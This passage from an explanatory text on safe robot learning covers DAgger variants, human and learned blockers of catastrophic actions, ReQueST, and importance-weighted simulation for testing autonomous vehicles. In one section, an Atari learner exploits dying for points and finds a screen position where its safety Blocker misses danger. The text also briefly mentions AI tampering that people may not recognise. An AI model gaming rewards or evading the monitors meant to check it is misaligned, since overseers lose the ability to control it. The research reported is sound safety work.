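1. Record an expert performing the task, and train a policy to copy the expert's actions.
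2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The labels change the bound on the extra cost of mistakes over *T* steps, which could reach ε*T*² for ordinary copying. For DAgger, after enough rounds, it is at most about

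*u* × *T* × ε,

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate that the best available policy achieves in the states visited during training, and *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the copying bound is 10. DAgger's main term is 0.1 if *u* is 1, but it is also 10 if one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps. Expert labels therefore help most when recovery is possible. As *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out, the bound also depends on some policy being able to achieve a low error in the visited states.

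Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. In each round they collected one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from farther away. DAgger collected the missing examples by letting the learner get stuck.

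The game put the kart back on the track after each fall, but a real robot could break or hurt someone while an early policy was learning. Later versions of DAgger give the learner less freedom. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes SafeDAgger, in which a second model predicts whether the learner's action would be close to the expert's, and the expert takes over if not. Closeness is an imperfect measure of safety, since wheels can grip at one speed and slip at a slightly higher one.

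*Physical AI* covers two other arrangements. In HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help if an ensemble of policies disagrees or if it estimates a low chance of completing the task. ThriftyDAgger needs less attention from the expert, but it relies on both estimates. If all the policies make the same mistake, the robot might never ask for help.

### People who block dangerous actions

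A person can also let a program learn by trial and error while blocking its worst choices. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Their method has four steps:

1. A person watches every action that the program proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the program receives a penalty.
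2. The system records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
3. After 4.5 hours, the researchers train a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, even if it sometimes blocks harmless actions.
4. The Blocker replaces the person and continues to watch the program.

Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where a character must escape a coyote, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

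An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed because the learner could earn more points by dying and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the learner found a position at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the death rate with the retrained Blocker was 20 times lower. Even so, a learner that searches for high scores can also find dangerous situations that the Blocker misses.

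Penalties alone did not make the programs safe. In Pong, a trained program's probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30% as training continued. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since a program that avoids catastrophes stops seeing examples of them. The Blocker therefore had to remain in place.

The amount of human work depends on how often the program attempts something catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

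time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of human oversight (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per example × 120 examples). Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 decisions, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. An hour of human oversight is therefore less informative when the learner is careful, just as a log is less informative when the operators are careful.

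*UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, while a person remains available to take over. This reduces the operator's work, but the second agent has to judge unfamiliar situations reliably.

Blocking an action keeps its outcome out of the log. If a handler stopped the robot before every fast crossing of a wet ramp, the log would contain many "blocked" labels but no fast crossings. A Blocker trained on this log would learn what the handler considered dangerous, which may be enough to keep the ban in place. But an engineer could not calculate a fall rate from the log to decide whether the ban was necessary.

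The method also works only when a person has time to react. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the program could avoid at the last moment. In a task where the decisive mistake comes hundreds of steps before the catastrophe, the person would have to foresee the mistake's consequences, not just recognize an imminent accident.

### Judging imagined behavior

People can also judge dangerous behavior that has never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which asks a person to label imagined runs:

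1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behavior.
2. Use it to generate four kinds of imagined run: those whose reward is most uncertain, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like the runs already labeled.
3. Ask a person which parts are good, unsafe or neutral, and train a reward model on the answers.
4. Repeat until the person is satisfied, and then let the agent plan with the two models.

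The runs with high predicted rewards expose behavior that the reward model wrongly favors. Those with low predicted rewards show dangerous situations without anyone having to cause them. In a simple navigation task, ReQueST identified every unsafe state in the test set, and its agent never entered one. Agents trained with labels on real runs failed 75% of the time because those runs rarely reached the unsafe area.

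These experiments used simulated users who always gave correct labels. Reddy and colleagues also trained the environment model on data from random exploration, which could enter unsafe states. They suggest training it on safe demonstrations and past failures instead.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena in which an agent could collect three apples or fall off the edge. It took another ten hours to draw curves showing how good or bad each moment of an imagined run was, so most of the human effort went into building the environment model.

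The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard learning program collected all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Overall, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the contractors' unsafe runs and repeated the process, the new agent was about as safe as the first.

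That last result is encouraging for learning from safe logs, but the edge was a favorable test because a person can see it from a safe distance and tell when an agent is getting too close. In the ramp example, an environment model trained on version B might generate a video of a fast robot crossing the wet ramp and staying upright. Someone who judged only the video would call the crossing good. ReQueST can supply human judgment about an outcome, but the environment model still has to predict that outcome or at least show something the person recognizes as a warning.

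Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If a robot is holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, there may be no state between safe and broken. They suggest practicing with plastic cups, the same strategy as putting foam beside the ramp. They also note that people might not recognize some future harms, such as subtle tampering by an AI system.

### Simulating rare events

When engineers have a reliable simulator, they can create dangerous situations more often than they occur in life and correct for this with importance weights. Suppose an accurate simulator tests a robot that always goes fast. In 1,000 crossings with the usual 10% of wet ramps, the robot falls about five times. If the engineer makes 90% of the ramps wet, it falls about 45 times. Each wet crossing then has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the estimated fall rate is

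45 × (1/9) / 1,000 = 0.5%.

This is the correct answer, and the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.22. The ordinary simulation would need about nine times as many crossings to be as precise.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, apply this approach to traffic:

1. Build a simulation of ordinary traffic from driving data.
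2. Identify critical moments, when a crash could soon follow, and discard the other moments from the training data.
3. Train a neural network to choose how often the most threatening nearby vehicle should make a dangerous maneuver at those moments. Let the other vehicles drive normally.
4. Run the tests. Weight each crash by the probability of the other vehicles' behavior in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test.

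One way to apply the curse-of-rarity result is to discard the uncritical moments from the training data. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the data. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

In a simulated highway test, crashes became about 20,000 times more common. After weighting, the estimated crash rate, the mix of crash types, and the distribution of near-misses all matched those in ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

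Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two empty tracks, where computers added virtual traffic to what the car's sensors detected, so the car could collide with a virtual vehicle without hurting anyone. The crash estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million under ordinary simulated traffic.

The weighting requires overlap, meaning the test must be able to produce every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic. Engineers can ensure this inside a simulator because they control the probabilities, but training can still undermine it. When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same policy they were improving, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

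A simulator fitted to ordinary driving may also lack the unusual behavior that causes crashes. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, generate such behavior from a model of drivers' motives. Their simulated drivers have different preferences about speed, distance and time to a collision. Changing these preferences can produce a driver who cuts in quickly and leaves too little room. Their method was about 10,000 times faster than ordinary sampling at estimating rare events. It can produce maneuvers missing from a log, but their estimated frequency depends on whether the model describes real drivers correctly.

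### Dangers that the simulator leaves out

Importance weights correct for how often a simulator creates a situation, but they don't correct for mistakes about what happens next. If engineers built a ramp simulator from version B and assumed that wet ramps gave as much grip as dry ones, a million fast crossings would produce no falls, even if more of the ramps were wet.

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that they match ordinary simulated traffic on average. Their simulation varies the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so it does not test how a car handles a wet road. They suggest adding weather using large datasets and expert knowledge.

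Real trials can put an upper limit on how often dangers missing from the simulator cause falls. If the robot made 10,000 crossings in ordinary service and every fall had a cause that the simulator included, an engineer could add the rule-of-three bound of 0.03% to the simulator's estimate. The limit applies only to the same policy under similar conditions, so crossings made in a dry summer would provide little evidence about ice.

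Testers can use simulation to measure known dangers that are too rare or harmful to test directly. They can discover unknown dangers during real operation, but only as often as those dangers occur. If a simulation omits a danger that kills one person per 100 million miles, testers would probably not find it in any practical road test.

### Who bears the risk

Medical researchers usually randomize patients only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. When an operator refuses to take an action, there may be no such uncertainty. For example, researchers don't need to test penicillin in patients known to be allergic to it. But if engineers guessed at a robot's speed limit, the limit could be needlessly strict, so a cautious trial might be reasonable.

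The ramp's scoring rule penalizes a fall 100 times as much as it rewards the time saved by a fast crossing. A company may find that trade acceptable when its own robot falls onto foam, but it would not justify a trial on a public ramp, where the robot could injure a passerby who never agreed to take part and gains nothing from faster deliveries. The engineer should therefore keep bystanders out of the trial before calculating whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

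Collecting data on dangerous situations in simulation can still be hard on the people who provide it. Rahtz and colleagues report that their contractors did monotonous work for hours and that some had mild motion sickness. They recommend paying contractors well, giving them frequent breaks and dividing the work among many people.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish, before release, how often self-driving cars would kill or injure people, and that some uncertainty may remain even with better methods. They recommend regulations that can change as evidence accumulates. Under such rules, developers would still be collecting data during the first years of public use, while exposing other road users to risks they had not yet been able to measure.
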